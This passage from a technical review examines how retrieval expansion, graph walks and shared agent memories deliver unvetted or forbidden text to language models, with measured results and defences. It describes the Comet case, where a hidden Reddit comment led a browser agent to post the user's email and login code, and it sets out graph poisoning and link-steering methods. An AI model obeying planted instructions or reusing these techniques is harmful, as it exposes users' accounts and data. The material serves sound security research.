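Clustering makes bad additions rarer, but each one brings in more bad text. In the last row, every match in a bad document is itself bad, so the check rejects it and the parent never reaches the model.

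Searches don't match chunks at random, so an attacker can make a planted paragraph much more likely to be returned by placing it next to one that answers a common question. The system would then return the planted paragraph whenever that question matched its neighbor, even if the planted text made up a tiny share of the store and didn't resemble the question.

### Tools that return a whole page or thread

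When an agent opens a web page, an email thread or a software issue, the seed is often the page or thread itself, named by the user or the agent, rather than a short matching passage. The tool then returns whatever the page or thread contains. Many people may have written that material, and the user may be interested in only one of them.

This problem also arises on GitHub, a site where developers host code. Its issues are bug reports or requests with comments underneath, and on a public project the comments can come from strangers. In December 2025, GitHub added an optional Lockdown mode to the server through which AI agents read issues (GitHub, 2025). When an agent requests the comments on a public project's issue, this mode removes those by people who don't have permission to change the project's code. If the issue's author lacks that permission, the agent receives an error instead of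 the text. GitHub also states that its own coding agent never receives comments from users without that permission.

These systems check every comment they can deliver, so they avoid the gap left by checking only the seed. But they check who wrote the comment, and a trusted colleague can still paste in a hostile error log without noticing. The check can also fail, as in Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, which describes a flaw in Lockdown mode on servers with several users, where the software reused the first user's permission data for all later users.

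### A comment that took over a browser agent

In *Agentic Browser Security*, published in August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib disclosed an attack on Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an agent that can act on web pages. Both researchers work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. In their demonstration, a user opened a Reddit post and asked Comet to summarise the page. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text from readers until they click.

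After the user asked for the summary, Comet's agent followed the instructions without any further action by the user. It found the user's email address, requested a one-time login code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in the user's email and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment. An attacker could have used them to take over the account.

The attack worked because Comet passed the page's text to the model without separating it from the user's request, and because the agent could act on every site where the user was logged in. Perplexity's first fix, two days after the report, was incomplete. A later test seemed to show that the problem was fixed, but after publishing, Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack.

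This was a demonstration by researchers, with no known victim. Comet had checked neither the post nor the comments, so this was not a case of a checked passage with unchecked neighbours. The user had chosen the post, but that did not imply trust in the comments. A tool that returned only the post would have kept this comment from the model, although an attacker could still have written a hostile post.

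SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University confirmed that GitHub comments could be used to attack coding tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Microsoft (2026) has also observed injection attempts in public projects that feed issue text to AI agents, so the technique has spread beyond researchers' demonstrations.

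None of this work isolates a sentence window or a parent document as the cause of harm. The LlamaIndex tests compared retrieval with and without expansion, but measured only the quality of the answers. The attack reports did not test the model with the wanted text alone. A direct test would plant hostile text beside passages that answer the test questions, keep the search results the same, and compare the agent's behaviour with and without expansion. The percentages in the twelve-chunk example measure only how often bad text would reach the agent, which may ignore some of it.

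## Following graph links from a permitted passage to a forbidden one

A search that follows links between documents can start from one the user is allowed to read and, two links later, reach one that belongs to someone else. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured how often this happens when several tenants (organisations or departments that should not see each other's documents) share a store.

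### From a shared name to someone else's document

Hybrid retrieval combines similarity search with a walk through a knowledge graph. During indexing, software creates a node for every chunk and a node for every name it finds in the text, and links each chunk to the names it mentions. When a query arrives, the system takes four steps:

1. Similarity search returns the chunks closest to the query, and a filter limits the results to chunks the user may see.
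2. The system finds the graph node for each of these chunks.
3. A breadth-first walk starts from those nodes. It collects everything one link away, then everything two links away, up to a set depth. It treats all links alike, whereas some other methods spread a weight through the graph.
4. The system merges the matched chunks with whatever the walk collected, and gives the result to the model.

Suppose an engineer at a firm called Acme asks what infrastructure its login service depends on. The search returns Acme's own documents, and one of them mentions CloudCorp, a supplier that other tenants also use. The walk moves from that document to the CloudCorp node, and from there to a confidential incident report belonging to another tenant, Umbrella Security:

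permitted chunk → CloudCorp → forbidden chunk.

The filter kept *S* inside *P(u)*, the set of items that user *u* may see, but nothing kept *E(S)* inside it.

Each chunk node has the same owner and sensitivity level as its source document. A name node has neither, because documents from several tenants may mention the same supplier, server or employee, and the software merges these mentions into one node. A permission filter therefore has nothing to check on a name node.

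Thornton compares this flaw to the confused deputy, a classical security problem that Norm Hardy named in 1988. Hardy's example was a compiler with permission to write to a system directory, which also held a billing file. A user with no access to that file named it as the place to save debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it. A graph walk can likewise read the whole graph, and uses that access on behalf of a user who has less. Unlike Hardy's user, who had to name the forbidden file, the user of a hybrid system need not know that the forbidden document exists.

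### How often the walk crosses the boundary

Thornton counts an item as forbidden if it belongs to another tenant or if its sensitivity level is above the user's clearance. Name nodes never count. Leaving them aside, the main measures are:

- **Retrieval Pivot Risk**, the probability that the context for a query contains at least one forbidden item, or Pr(C \ P(u) ≠ ∅). In the tests, this is the share of queries for which it does.
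- **Leakage@k**, the number of forbidden items in the context, or |C \ P(u)|. Here *k* refers to the whole merged context, not to the ten chunks that the similarity search returns.
- **Pivot Depth**, the smallest number of links between a starting point and a forbidden item. The formal definition starts from the names, but the reported results start from the matched chunks, so the path through CloudCorp has a depth of two.

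The main test used 1,000 synthetic documents from four invented tenants, with 350 ordinary questions and 150 adversarial ones that mentioned shared names or asked about other tenants' affairs. Two further tests used real text. One used 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, with five groups of departments as tenants. The other used 887 sections of annual reports from EDGAR, the US securities regulator's public database of company filings, with four industry sectors as tenants.

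| Collection and questions | Leaked with similarity search only | Leaked with hybrid retrieval | Forbidden items per question, out of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 350 ordinary | 0% | 95.4% | 16.0 of 110 |
| Synthetic, 150 adversarial | 0% | 94.7% | 19.4 of 110 |
| Enron, 200 | 0% | 69.5% | 7.1 of 45 |
| EDGAR, 200 | 0% | 8.5% | 0.4 of 39 |

No attacker was involved in the first row. Ordinary questions leaked as often as adversarial ones, and planting documents added little. In four further tests, an attacker planted between 9 and 20 chunks to steer the walk, and all ten questions in each test leaked. The average was about 20.5 forbidden items per question, barely more than the adversarial questions had produced with nothing planted. (The Enron figure covers a mixture of questions. Thornton's results section calls all 200 benign, but the description of the method has half of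 them as adversarial.)

A company could not stop these leaks by listing its shared suppliers and staff. Of the 334 ordinary questions that leaked, 175 leaked without passing through any of the names that the synthetic documents shared by design. The indexing software had also made nodes out of dates, sums of money and generic terms, and these connected tenants just as well. When Thornton rebuilt the collection with no deliberately shared names, 93% of the adversarial questions still leaked.

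That result also weakens the paper's explanation for the differences between collections. Thornton attributes these differences to how densely names connect the tenants, noting that the synthetic collection had 40 shared names, Enron 19 and EDGAR 13. But varying the number of deliberately shared names from 0 to 40 in the synthetic collection left the share of leaking questions between 93% and 95%, though it raised the average number of forbidden items from 21.5 to 34.5. The three collections also differ in size, subject and labelling, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of shared names.

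The rates depend heavily on where the boundaries lie, and Thornton drew all of them. If the synthetic documents were divided evenly among the four tenants, a user with clearance for internal documents could read 70% of one tenant's documents, or only 17.5% of the collection. Keywords determined the sensitivity labels for the Enron emails, and 92% were labeled public. A public email from another department still counts as forbidden, because access depends on the tenant as well as the sensitivity level. Some of the Enron leaks may therefore be messages that any employee could have read. The EDGAR filings are all public documents. These tests show that the walk readily crosses a boundary, but they don't measure how often a real company's system would reveal a secret.

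Every leak occurred at a depth of exactly two, which Thornton calls a structural invariant. This follows from the design, because the first link from a matched chunk leads to a name, which never counts as a leak, and the walk stops after two links by default. A graph with more links between names could leak at greater depths.

Some of the leaked material reached the answers. On synthetic questions with known leaks, Thornton reports contamination rates of 0.32 for leaked names and 0.07 for leaked facts in answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Enron, the rates for GPT-5.2 were 0.08 for names and 0.005 for facts.

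### Checking permission again after the walk

Thornton's remedy is per-hop authorization, which checks the user's permission again for every node the walk reaches. A node *v* stays in the context only if

tenant(v) = tenant(u) and sensitivity(v) ≤ clearance(u).

This corresponds to making Hardy's compiler run with the user's authority instead of its own. With the check in place, no question caused a leak in any of the three collections. For the ordinary synthetic questions, 56 of the 110 items remained, compared with ten from similarity search alone. The median retrieval time did not rise.

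The check and the leakage measure use the same labels, so the check removes exactly the items that the measure counts. The count must therefore be zero whatever the attacker does, unless the code has a bug. This result confirms that the check works as written, but it is more informative that the check added little overhead and kept many permitted items.

The paper's explanation of why the check works does not match the implementation. Name nodes have an empty tenant label, so they fail the check. Thornton argues that removing them cuts the path at the first link, before the walk can reach a forbidden chunk, and accepts that this effectively switches off the walk through names. But the software filters the results only after an unrestricted walk has finished. The walk has already collected the forbidden chunks by then, and removing the name nodes does not remove those chunks.

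The paper's averages confirm this. Of the 110 items, 16 were forbidden and 94 were permitted or neutral. The check kept 56 of the 94, and Thornton attributes the loss of the other 38 entirely to the removal of name nodes. A filter that removed only the names would therefore have left all 16 forbidden chunks in the context. The check removed those chunks because of their tenant and sensitivity labels.

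A system that only drops the unlabelled names would still leak. Stopping the walk at every node that fails the check would block the leak, but it would also lose most of what the graph contributes, because the walk could no longer pass through any name. The 46 or so permitted items beyond the original ten suggest that the walk did pass through names in the tests.

Filtering after the walk also leaves less room for permitted chunks. By default, the walk stops after 100 nodes, and on average the check then discarded 54 of them. A walk that could pass through names but skipped forbidden chunks would leave more room for permitted ones.

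### Wrong labels, a cap on the walk and a finer scheme

The check relies on the chunk labels, so it can fail when they are wrong. Thornton tested this by randomly changing the sensitivity labels of up to 5% of the nodes, and still measured no leakage. Thornton attributes this to the tenant labels, which the test left intact. But tenant labels cannot protect against every such error, because a restricted document from the user's own tenant that was wrongly marked as public would pass both parts of the check. If the scoring also relied on the altered labels, it would have missed these cases.

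In another test, an attacker forged the tenant label on planted documents. This gave the attacker no access to existing documents, whose labels stayed correct. Neither test put the user's own tenant label on a forbidden chunk, which would be the dangerous error. Thornton recommends that the system assign the labels itself and never accept them from uploaders.

The policies were also much simpler than those of most large organisations, where access may depend on groups, temporary grants and exceptions. The same check could apply any rule that the software can evaluate from a node's labels, but Thornton did not test it with more complex rules.

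Capping the number of nodes visited also reduced leakage, even without a permission check. Thornton ran 100 adversarial questions at each of 27 combinations of settings. None leaked when the walk stopped after 25 nodes, about 66% leaked at 50, and about 93% leaked at 100. A breadth-first walk visits the names in the matched chunks before the other chunks linked to those names, so it can hit a small cap before it reaches another document. This protection is a side effect of the visiting order, and a question whose matched chunks mention only a few names would leave room for forbidden chunks. The cap also shuts out permitted documents.

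Thornton also proposes, but did not test, a finer scheme in which each name carries the set of tenants whose documents mention it. The walk could pass through a name if the user's tenant is in that set, and the system would then check every chunk on arrival. This would restore the names that the simpler check discards, but it would add little protection at the first link, because any name reached from the user's own document has the user's tenant in its set. Most of the protection would again come from the check on arrival.

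Restoring the names could create another leak. The system gives the model each name with its type and its top three relations, and those relations may come from another tenant's documents. A user allowed to see the name CloudCorp could learn that it supplies a competitor without receiving any chunk that mentions this. Thornton's measures would miss this leak because they never count name nodes.

Graph systems do leak this kind of information. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sent extraction queries to systems built on emails and medical conversations. The graph systems revealed less of the original text than ordinary RAG did, but more about entities and their relations. To prevent such leaks, the finer scheme would also have to store and check the source of each relation.

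### Poisoning a graph

A permission check does not protect a store's integrity. If an attacker could label a planted document as the victim's own, the check would let the system retrieve it for the victim's staff. Whether the planted text changes any answers depends partly on how the system builds and searches its graph.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, tested this on Microsoft's GraphRAG system. During indexing, a language model reads each chunk and writes short descriptions of the entities and relations in it. The software then groups related entities into communities and adds a summary of each. The model receives the descriptions and summaries alongside the original chunks.

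An existing attack, PoisonedRAG, plants passages that closely resemble a particular question and give a wrong answer to it. It worked less well on GraphRAG than on ordinary RAG, and Liang and colleagues give two reasons. When the indexing model processes planted and genuine text together, it may leave out the false claim or write a description that agrees with the genuine text. At query time, GraphRAG also gives priority to relations whose entities have many links, and a newly planted entity has few.

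The GRAGPoison attack targets a relation that several questions depend on. For example, a system may need to know which technique a piece of malware uses before it can answer how to stop the malware or how to detect it, so one false relation can corrupt both answers. The attack presents the false relation as an update to the true one, which makes the contradiction less obvious. It also adds more false relations so that the planted entity has enough links to rank highly.

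| Questions | PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GRAGPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

These figures are the share of targeted questions that the system answered wrongly. They may include some questions it would have got wrong anyway, so the differences between columns are more reliable than the figures themselves. In tests where the attacker knew the graph, adding three supporting relations raised the success rate by 40–60%.

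The advantage of attacking relations did not carry over to a different system. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) compared the two approaches on UK building guidance, using LightRAG, an open-source program that also combines text chunks with a graph. Each attack could plant five passages for each of 150 questions. Passages that resembled the question succeeded for 33 questions and relation-level poisoning for 22, the opposite of the preregistered prediction.

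He used a stricter standard than Liang and colleagues, counting an attack as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value and omitted the correct one. The relation-level passages also contained claims about where a rule applied, and were not framed as updates. So the two studies do not directly contradict each other, but a developer cannot assume that the graph is always the easier target or that it always offers protection.

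He also found a way around a provenance filter that dropped chunks that did not come from a registered document. The filter cut the success rate of relation-level poisoning from 15.7% to 2.3%, and none of the remaining successes cited a planted chunk. He captured the full context three times for each of two questions from a later batch, and every capture contained the planted claim in the graph's entity or relation descriptions.

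A test with a harmless document showed how common this route is. A genuine amendment to the guidance was indexed but left off the register. The filter blocked its chunks, but its wording still reached the model through the graph descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions that could be checked. The filter could not act on the descriptions because they had no record of their source. The same weakness leaves name nodes without an owner.

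### Small changes to the links and the starting point

An attacker who can edit a finished graph doesn't need to plant any documents. Park, Le and Cooper (2026), in *Hop-Decayed Influence*, changed the summaries, links and ranking scores that a system computes during indexing. To choose targets, they took a sample of expected questions and gave each node *v* an influence score,

I(v) = Σ λ^d(s,v),

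where *d(s, v)* is the number of links between the node and a starting point *s*, and the sum runs over all the starting points of all the questions. With λ at 0.5, a node one link away from a starting point gains a half, and a node two links away gains a quarter. Nodes more than four links away gain nothing. Nodes near the starting points of many questions therefore score highest.

The attack turned between 88% and 94% of previously correct answers into wrong ones, across two systems and two sets of questions. In the case that needed the fewest changes, Park and colleagues altered 49 ranking scores out of 311,419 structures (0.016%). In the other three cases, adding misleading links worked best and took between 300 and 450 changes, which came to nearly 5% of the structures in Microsoft's GraphRAG.

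The threat is narrower than these figures suggest, because the attacker must be able to write to the finished index, as an insider or someone who has broken into the database might. Attacks that only plant text were also nearly as effective in the same tests, with success rates between 80% and 89%. Index edits are still a distinct problem for anyone checking a store, because a scan of every document would miss them. Changing a link or a score alters *E(S)* without changing the source documents.

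Changing the seeds has a similar effect, since the walk starts from them. In *GraphRAG-LTM*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced up to five words in each question with close substitutes, chosen to push the original matches down the ranking. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. In one setting, the score fell from 52.3 to 37.6 when the attacker could see only the ranking of results, and to 26.2 when the attacker could also use the search model's gradients. It fell to 23.7 when the attacker then deleted 5% of the links in each question's graph, starting with those that bridged different documents.

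Deleting links hurt retrieval more when the question had also been changed. In a separate test, Tang and colleagues measured how well the system retrieved the passages it needed. It scored 38.3 with no attack, 37.0 when only links were deleted, 37.9 when an attacker who saw the ranking changed only the question, and 31.3 with both changes. One explanation they offer is that the system can follow the graph back to the right evidence after a poor start, as long as the bridging links are there.

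In the same results, changing the question barely affected the retrieval of the necessary passages, yet the answers became clearly worse, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the shifted seeds. The altered wording may have misled the model directly. The scenario requires someone other than the user to alter the question, for instance by compromising a component that rewrites queries before the search.

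### A wrong starting point without an attacker

A graph search can also go wrong when nobody has interfered and every document is accurate. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, Julka (2026) describes a system that was asked which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I, but the system started from Ramesses II, the pharaoh of a neighbouring temple, and collected a consistent set of facts connected to him. It answered Ramesses II all five times it was asked.

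Julka calls this retrieval-state lock-in. Many methods for detecting unreliable answers run the same question through the model several times and treat agreement as a sign of confidence. If every attempt starts from the same wrong name, they all retrieve much the same evidence and repeat the same mistake. Lock-in can also happen when the search keeps finding nothing and the model falls back on what it learned in training.

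Across six question sets, with five answers per question, 42% of the graph system's wrong answers showed no disagreement. The figure for ordinary similarity search was 59%, so the problem is not specific to graphs. Both figures are upper limits on lock-in, because a model can also repeat a mistake despite having good evidence.

In a stress test that allowed only graph retrieval, Julka could separate the two causes. On one set of questions, 130 wrong answers showed no disagreement. The search had found nothing in 110 of these cases and had retrieved a wrong but coherent neighbourhood in the other 20. Software can easily detect an empty result, but a wrong neighbourhood is harder to detect because it passes a check on whether the graph connects the question to the answer. In the Osireion case, the only warning came from comparing the answer with the retrieved passages, which contradicted it.

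Julka then tried accepting an answer only if repeated answers agreed, the passages supported it, and the graph connected it to the question. Only 7.7% of answers met all three conditions, but 91.9% of those were correct, compared with 69.7% of all answers.

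## Associative retrieval by spreading activation and PageRank

Associative retrieval finds items through their links to other items, whether or not they resemble the query. The graph walk in Thornton's tests did this crudely, by collecting everything within two links. Other methods score each item by how strongly its links connect it to the starting points, and return only the highest-scoring items. The idea comes from research on human memory.

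### Spreading activation in human memory

In the 1960s, Ross Quillian modelled memory as a network of concepts. A search in this network spreads activation from two or more concepts until the activated regions meet. Collins and Loftus (1975) extended this theory in *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing* to explain a range of experiments. *SA-RAG* (Pavlović, Krész and Hajdu, 2026) describes later versions of the theory, in which an active concept activates all its neighbours at once, stronger links carry more activation, and activation weakens with distance.

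*Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (Anderson, 1983) describes experiments on how people divide this activation. In one, the more facts people had learned about a person or place, the longer they took to recognise any one of them, which is known as the fan effect. Anderson explains this by assuming that each concept divides a limited amount of activation among its links according to their relative strength. New facts can therefore make old ones harder to retrieve. After people learned invented facts about Napoleon, they took longer to recognise true ones.

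Links can also mislead. In another experiment, people learned that a doctor touched a debutante and that the same doctor amused a lawyer. They were slower and made more errors when rejecting the false pairing of "touched" and "lawyer" than when the two sentences had no person in common. On Anderson's account, activation from the two words met through the doctor, although no sentence contained both.

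Some psychologists dispute the details. *The Fan Effect* notes that extra facts interfere with recall only under some conditions, and attributes this partly to how people organise facts into mental models of situations.

Recalling an event also tends to bring back its surroundings. People who recall one item from a list are more likely to recall the items they learned next to it. *Explicit Sequence Memory in Recall of Temporally-structured Episodes* (Stern, Katz and Sadeh, 2020) calls this the temporal contiguity effect. *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed* reports that the effect persists even with a sixteen-second distraction between words. A common explanation is that remembering an item recovers the mental context in which the person learned it. Brain recordings described in *Electrophysiological signatures of memory reactivation in humans*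 fit this explanation, since the activity for two items was less alike the further apart they had been in the list. Similarly, an agent that returns the conversation around a stored fact brings back whatever else that conversation contained.

### Links that strengthen with use

*HeLa-Mem* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent memory whose links change with use. Each turn of a conversation is a node, with weak links between consecutive turns. Whenever a search returns two turns together, the weight of the link between them increases by 0.02, while unused links weaken.

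For each query, a turn first gets a base score *B*, which depends on its similarity to the query, any shared keywords and its age. High-scoring turns then pass on part of their scores:

F(j) = B(j) + β Σ B(i) w_ij.

Here *F(j)* is the final score of turn *j*, *w_ij* is the weight of its link to turn *i*, and the sum runs over its neighbours. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how much score spreads. Suppose a turn has a base score of 0.2 and three neighbours that score 0.8 each, each linked to it with weight 0.5. It gains 0.1 × 3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12, for a final score of 0.32.

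The model receives the ten turns with the highest base scores, which are the seeds, plus a limited number of turns from expansion with the highest final scores. A check on only the seeds would miss the turns added by expansion. The links also depend on past searches, so the same question can retrieve different neighbours later.

The measured benefit of spreading activation is modest. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between two people, turning it off lowered the average score from 34.7 to 32.2 with GPT-4o-mini.

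### Personalized PageRank

HippoRAG, a widely used graph memory, spreads scores over many links instead of one. According to Pavlović and colleagues, a language model builds a knowledge graph from the documents and picks out the names in each query. HippoRAG then matches those names to nodes in the graph, which become the starting points for the Personalized PageRank algorithm.

PageRank began as Google's method of ranking web pages by how often a random walk along links would visit them. The personalized version keeps returning the walk to chosen starting points. Millidge (2025), in *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations*, contrasts it with similarity search, which in effect takes only one step from the query. The scores satisfy

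π = αr + (1 − α)Pᵀπ.

- **π** lists one score for each node: the share of its time that the walk spends there in the long run. The scores add up to 1.
- **α** is the restart probability, the chance at each step that the walk jumps back to a starting point. (Some authors, including Millidge, use α for the chance of continuing.)
- **r** sets how the restarts are divided among the starting points. With two equally important names, each gets half.
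- **P** holds the probability of each step. The chance of going from node *u* to node *v* is the weight of the link between them divided by str(*u*), the total weight of all *u*'s links.
- **ᵀ** swaps the rows and columns of *P*, so that each node's score adds up what its neighbours send it.

Suppose a question names Acme's login service. One record mentions the login service and CloudCorp, and a second mentions only CloudCorp. If the graph contains nothing else and all its links have equal weight, the equation gives these scores:

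| Node | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Login service (starting point) | 57.8% | 34.4% |
| First record | 31.1% | 36.0% |
| CloudCorp | 8.9% | 21.2% |
| Second record | 2.2% | 8.5% |

The second record gets a score even though the question never mentions CloudCorp. In *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) ran HippoRAG 2, the current version, with α set to 0.5 and gave the model the five highest-scoring records.

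### Memories that do not resemble the question

Designers want associative retrieval because a memory can matter to a question without resembling it. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 125 such cases. In one, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and much later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, so the allergy should change the answer, but the two messages share no obvious words or topic.

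Li and colleagues placed each fact in a long conversation history, continued for 38 more sessions, and then asked about the fact both directly and indirectly. These are some of the results, using the larger of two embedding models for the systems that search:

| Memory | Recalled the fact when asked directly | Fact reached the context for the indirect question | Applied the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
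| Fact placed in the context | – | 100% | 84.0% |
| Similarity search | 97.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 96.0% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| A-Mem (linked notes) | 100% | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| MemoryOS (stored profile plus search) | 96.8% | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| Short profile, always in the context | 98.4% | – | 68.8% |

The graph memories do not solve the problem. HippoRAG 2 can link macarons to almonds only if the stored text connects them, and the user never mentioned that macarons contain almonds. The language model can make the connection, but it receives the allergy only if the search has already selected it. Some systems applied facts more often than they retrieved them, so some of their correct answers probably came from general caution.

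These figures do not measure how often such questions arise in practice, because Li and colleagues discarded the 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks in which the fact resembled the question. GPT-5-mini also judged its own answers, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The best-performing profile was a text file of at most 200 lines, which a model rewrote after each session. Li and colleagues present it as a diagnostic test rather than a recommended design, and warn that it exposes more private information.

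Links help more when the documents themselves contain the connection. To find the birthplace of the director of *Pulp Fiction*, a system needs one passage that names Quentin Tarantino as the director and another that gives his birthplace. Dury (2026), in *Association ≠ Similarity*, trained a small network on pairs of passages needed to answer the same question. On one set of questions, the share of required passages in the top five results rose from 83.1% to 91.6%, but the training pairs included those for the test questions. When those pairs were excluded, the share was 83.2%. Developers of a real system would not know in advance which passages their users' questions will need.

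Graph searches don't need those pairs, but their advantage is inconsistent. Pavlović and colleagues compared HippoRAG 2 and their own spreading method, SA-RAG, with a plain similarity search that returned 30 passages. With the model Gemma 3, the plain search scored highest for correctness on one set of 500 questions, at 0.454, against 0.443 for SA-RAG and 0.390 for HippoRAG 2. On another set, the plain search scored lowest, at 0.584, against 0.649 for SA-RAG and 0.615 for HippoRAG 2.

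### What keeps the spread in bounds

Without limits, activation eventually spreads everywhere. Pavlović and colleagues cite a 2009 study showing that unrestricted spreading settles into a pattern that hardly depends on the query. Designers limit the spread in several ways.

A higher restart probability α keeps the walk near its starting points. At α = 0.5, the walk takes three steps in a row without restarting only 12.5% of the time, compared with 51.2% at α = 0.2. Other systems reduce activation at each step or stop after a fixed number of steps.

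Dividing a node's output among its links limits the influence of hubs, much as in Anderson's account of the fan effect. If 100 records mention CloudCorp with equal weight, each receives a hundredth of what CloudCorp passes on. PageRank makes this division through *P*. Pattichis and Dovrolis (2026) propose a memory that combines it with decay and a fixed number of steps in *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems*, but have not yet tested the memory's retrieval. HeLa-Mem's formula does not divide a turn's score among its links, so a turn with many links can pass its full score along each one, scaled only by β and the link's weight.

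SA-RAG instead discards nodes whose activation stays at or below a threshold. Without this pruning, the average input on one set of questions rose from about 3,300 tokens to 9,500, even though inputs were truncated to fit the model's context window.

The last limit is the top-*k* cut. If *k* is five, PageRank can deliver at most five unvetted records, however large the graph. None of these limits tests whether a record is trustworthy or whether the user may read it. A forbidden record in the top five reaches the model unless the system also checks permission, for instance with per-hop authorization.

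### Steering the search with links

The top-*k* cut also means that a record moving up the ranking can push another out, and links affect the ranking. In a shared memory, several parties may add links to the same graph, including the other speaker in a conversation, other agents, and tools that save what they fetch. Fei and colleagues show that one writer can change which of another writer's records reach the model without altering those records and without the model reading anything the first writer wrote. They call this selection steering.

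In the main example, an agent must send money to whichever of two authors was born first. A second, compromised agent shares the first agent's memory and adds six links, which lift a genuine but unrelated passage to the top of the results. The first agent then pays the wrong author.

Every record in the context is authentic and would pass a check on its origin, so C \ V is empty. The attack changes which records are missing, and the links that cause this never enter the context, so checking the context cannot detect the attack.

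The effect of a new link is easy to estimate. Suppose a writer adds a link of weight *W* from a starting point *s* to a record *t*. The walk is at *s* for a share π(*s*) of the time, and continues instead of restarting with probability 1 − α. The links at *s* previously had a total weight of str(*s*), so the walk now takes the new link with probability W / (W + str(s)). Multiplying these together, and adding up the result over all the starting points that receive such a link, gives the score that the links capture for *t*:

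κ(W) = (1 − α) Σ π(s) W / (W + str(s)).

With α = 0.5, one starting point *s* with π(s) = 0.5 and str(s) = 4, and a new link with W = 4, the captured score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4/8 = 0.125. The old neighbours of *s* together lose the same amount, much as the invented facts about Napoleon weakened access to the true ones. However large W is, the captured score cannot exceed 0.25, because that is all *s* has to pass on.

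The selection changes, or flips, if the extra score lifts *t* above the weakest record in the top *k*. If that record's score is *m_k*, the condition is

π(t) + κ(W) > m_k.

Suppose *t* starts at 0.02 and the fifth-placed record has 0.12. The link of weight 4 raises *t* to 0.145, enough to enter the top five, while a link of weight 1 would raise it only to 0.07. This version ignores the score that the selected records lose. The full version includes those losses and divides the gain of the best record outside the top *k* by the gap it has to close. It predicts a flip when this ratio exceeds 1.

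The formula uses only the graph as it was before the attack, so an operator can estimate in advance which questions are vulnerable. Fei and colleagues tested this by fixing their predictions for a new HippoRAG 2 graph before attacking it. The ratio ranked the flips with an AUC of 0.99, meaning that a random selection that flipped had a higher ratio than a random one that did not 99% of the time. The predicted flip rates were too low by at most 5.3 percentage points, mainly because the formula leaves out walks that return to *t* along the new link.

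On four other graphs, adding six links, each with a weight of at most one, changed between 32% and 50% of the selections that used PageRank. The researchers inserted these links directly because HippoRAG 2 accepts only text from its users. In a separate test, they added short passages and let the system extract the links. This changed the selection for 36.5% of 200 questions without any of the added passages being selected. Adding passages about unrelated entities did not change any selections.

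### Which memories were vulnerable

Fei and colleagues examined ten search methods in five systems. They classed a method as exposed if added links could bring new records into consideration or raise a record's score without limit. Five were exposed: HippoRAG 2's PageRank search, one ranking option in Graphiti (a graph memory from the company Zep), the graph search in the agent memory Mem0, and both methods tested in Microsoft's GraphRAG. All ten behaved as predicted. The other five included Mem0's similarity search and Graphiti's default ranking, where links do not affect the order of results.

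One GraphRAG method answers questions from summaries of communities of related entities. Fei and colleagues tested the same kind of grouping on Graphiti's graphs and found that an ordinary remark could move an entity into the wrong community. One speaker's comment connecting a Prius with a cabin moved the Prius from a community of 60 entities to a community of three, and the system then retrieved the wrong summary for a question about the other speaker's car. Three such remarks moved half the entities tested.

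The damage to answers and actions varied widely:

| Memory and attack | Correct before the attack | Wrong after it | Wrong with the own-records rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphiti, resubmitting the victim's own facts | 66 answers | 70% | 1 answer |
| Graphiti, one contradicting remark | 66 answers | 64% | 1 answer |
| HippoRAG 2, added links | 499 money transfers | 22 (4%) | 0 |
| Shared agent memory, added links | 132 money transfers | 14 (11%) | 0 |
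| HippoRAG 2, added text | 140 answers | 8 (6%) | 4 |

The first row concerns Graphiti's option to rank facts by how often they have been mentioned. Resubmitting an existing fact counts as another mention, so a writer who resubmits other facts can push the needed one out of the top ten. The 70% figure covers only questions for which ten resubmissions were enough to do this, and the ranking option is not the default, so the figure is not a general failure rate.

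In the second row, a contradicting remark led Graphiti to mark a true fact as expired, and the application searched only for valid facts. A-MemGuard, a published defence against poisoned memories, prevented none of the 42 resulting errors.

Changing the selection often left the answer unchanged. With HippoRAG 2 on LoCoMo, one attack changed nearly all the selections but lowered accuracy only from 30.3% to 27.8%.

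### Counting links only at their writer's own records

Fei and colleagues propose the own-records rule. When the system searches on behalf of one party, it uses a link added by another writer only if the link touches one of that writer's own records. The search would ignore the six links in the money-transfer example because they touched none of the attacker's records. Other writers' records stay in the store, along with the links that connect them to shared names, so the search can still find those records.

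The rule also has to cover where the walk restarts, because HippoRAG 2 starts some walks from records whose text matches the question. Another party's record may keep the score it earns from such a match, but it may not pass that score to its neighbours or reduce the restart weight of the names in the question. Without these two restrictions, the rule can be worse than no defence. When an attacker added 20 passages for each starting name, the share of selections that changed with none of the attacker's records in the results was 26.5% with no defence, 62.0% with only the rule for links, and 8.0% with the full rule.

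For PageRank, Fei and colleagues prove that any change one writer makes to links is limited by

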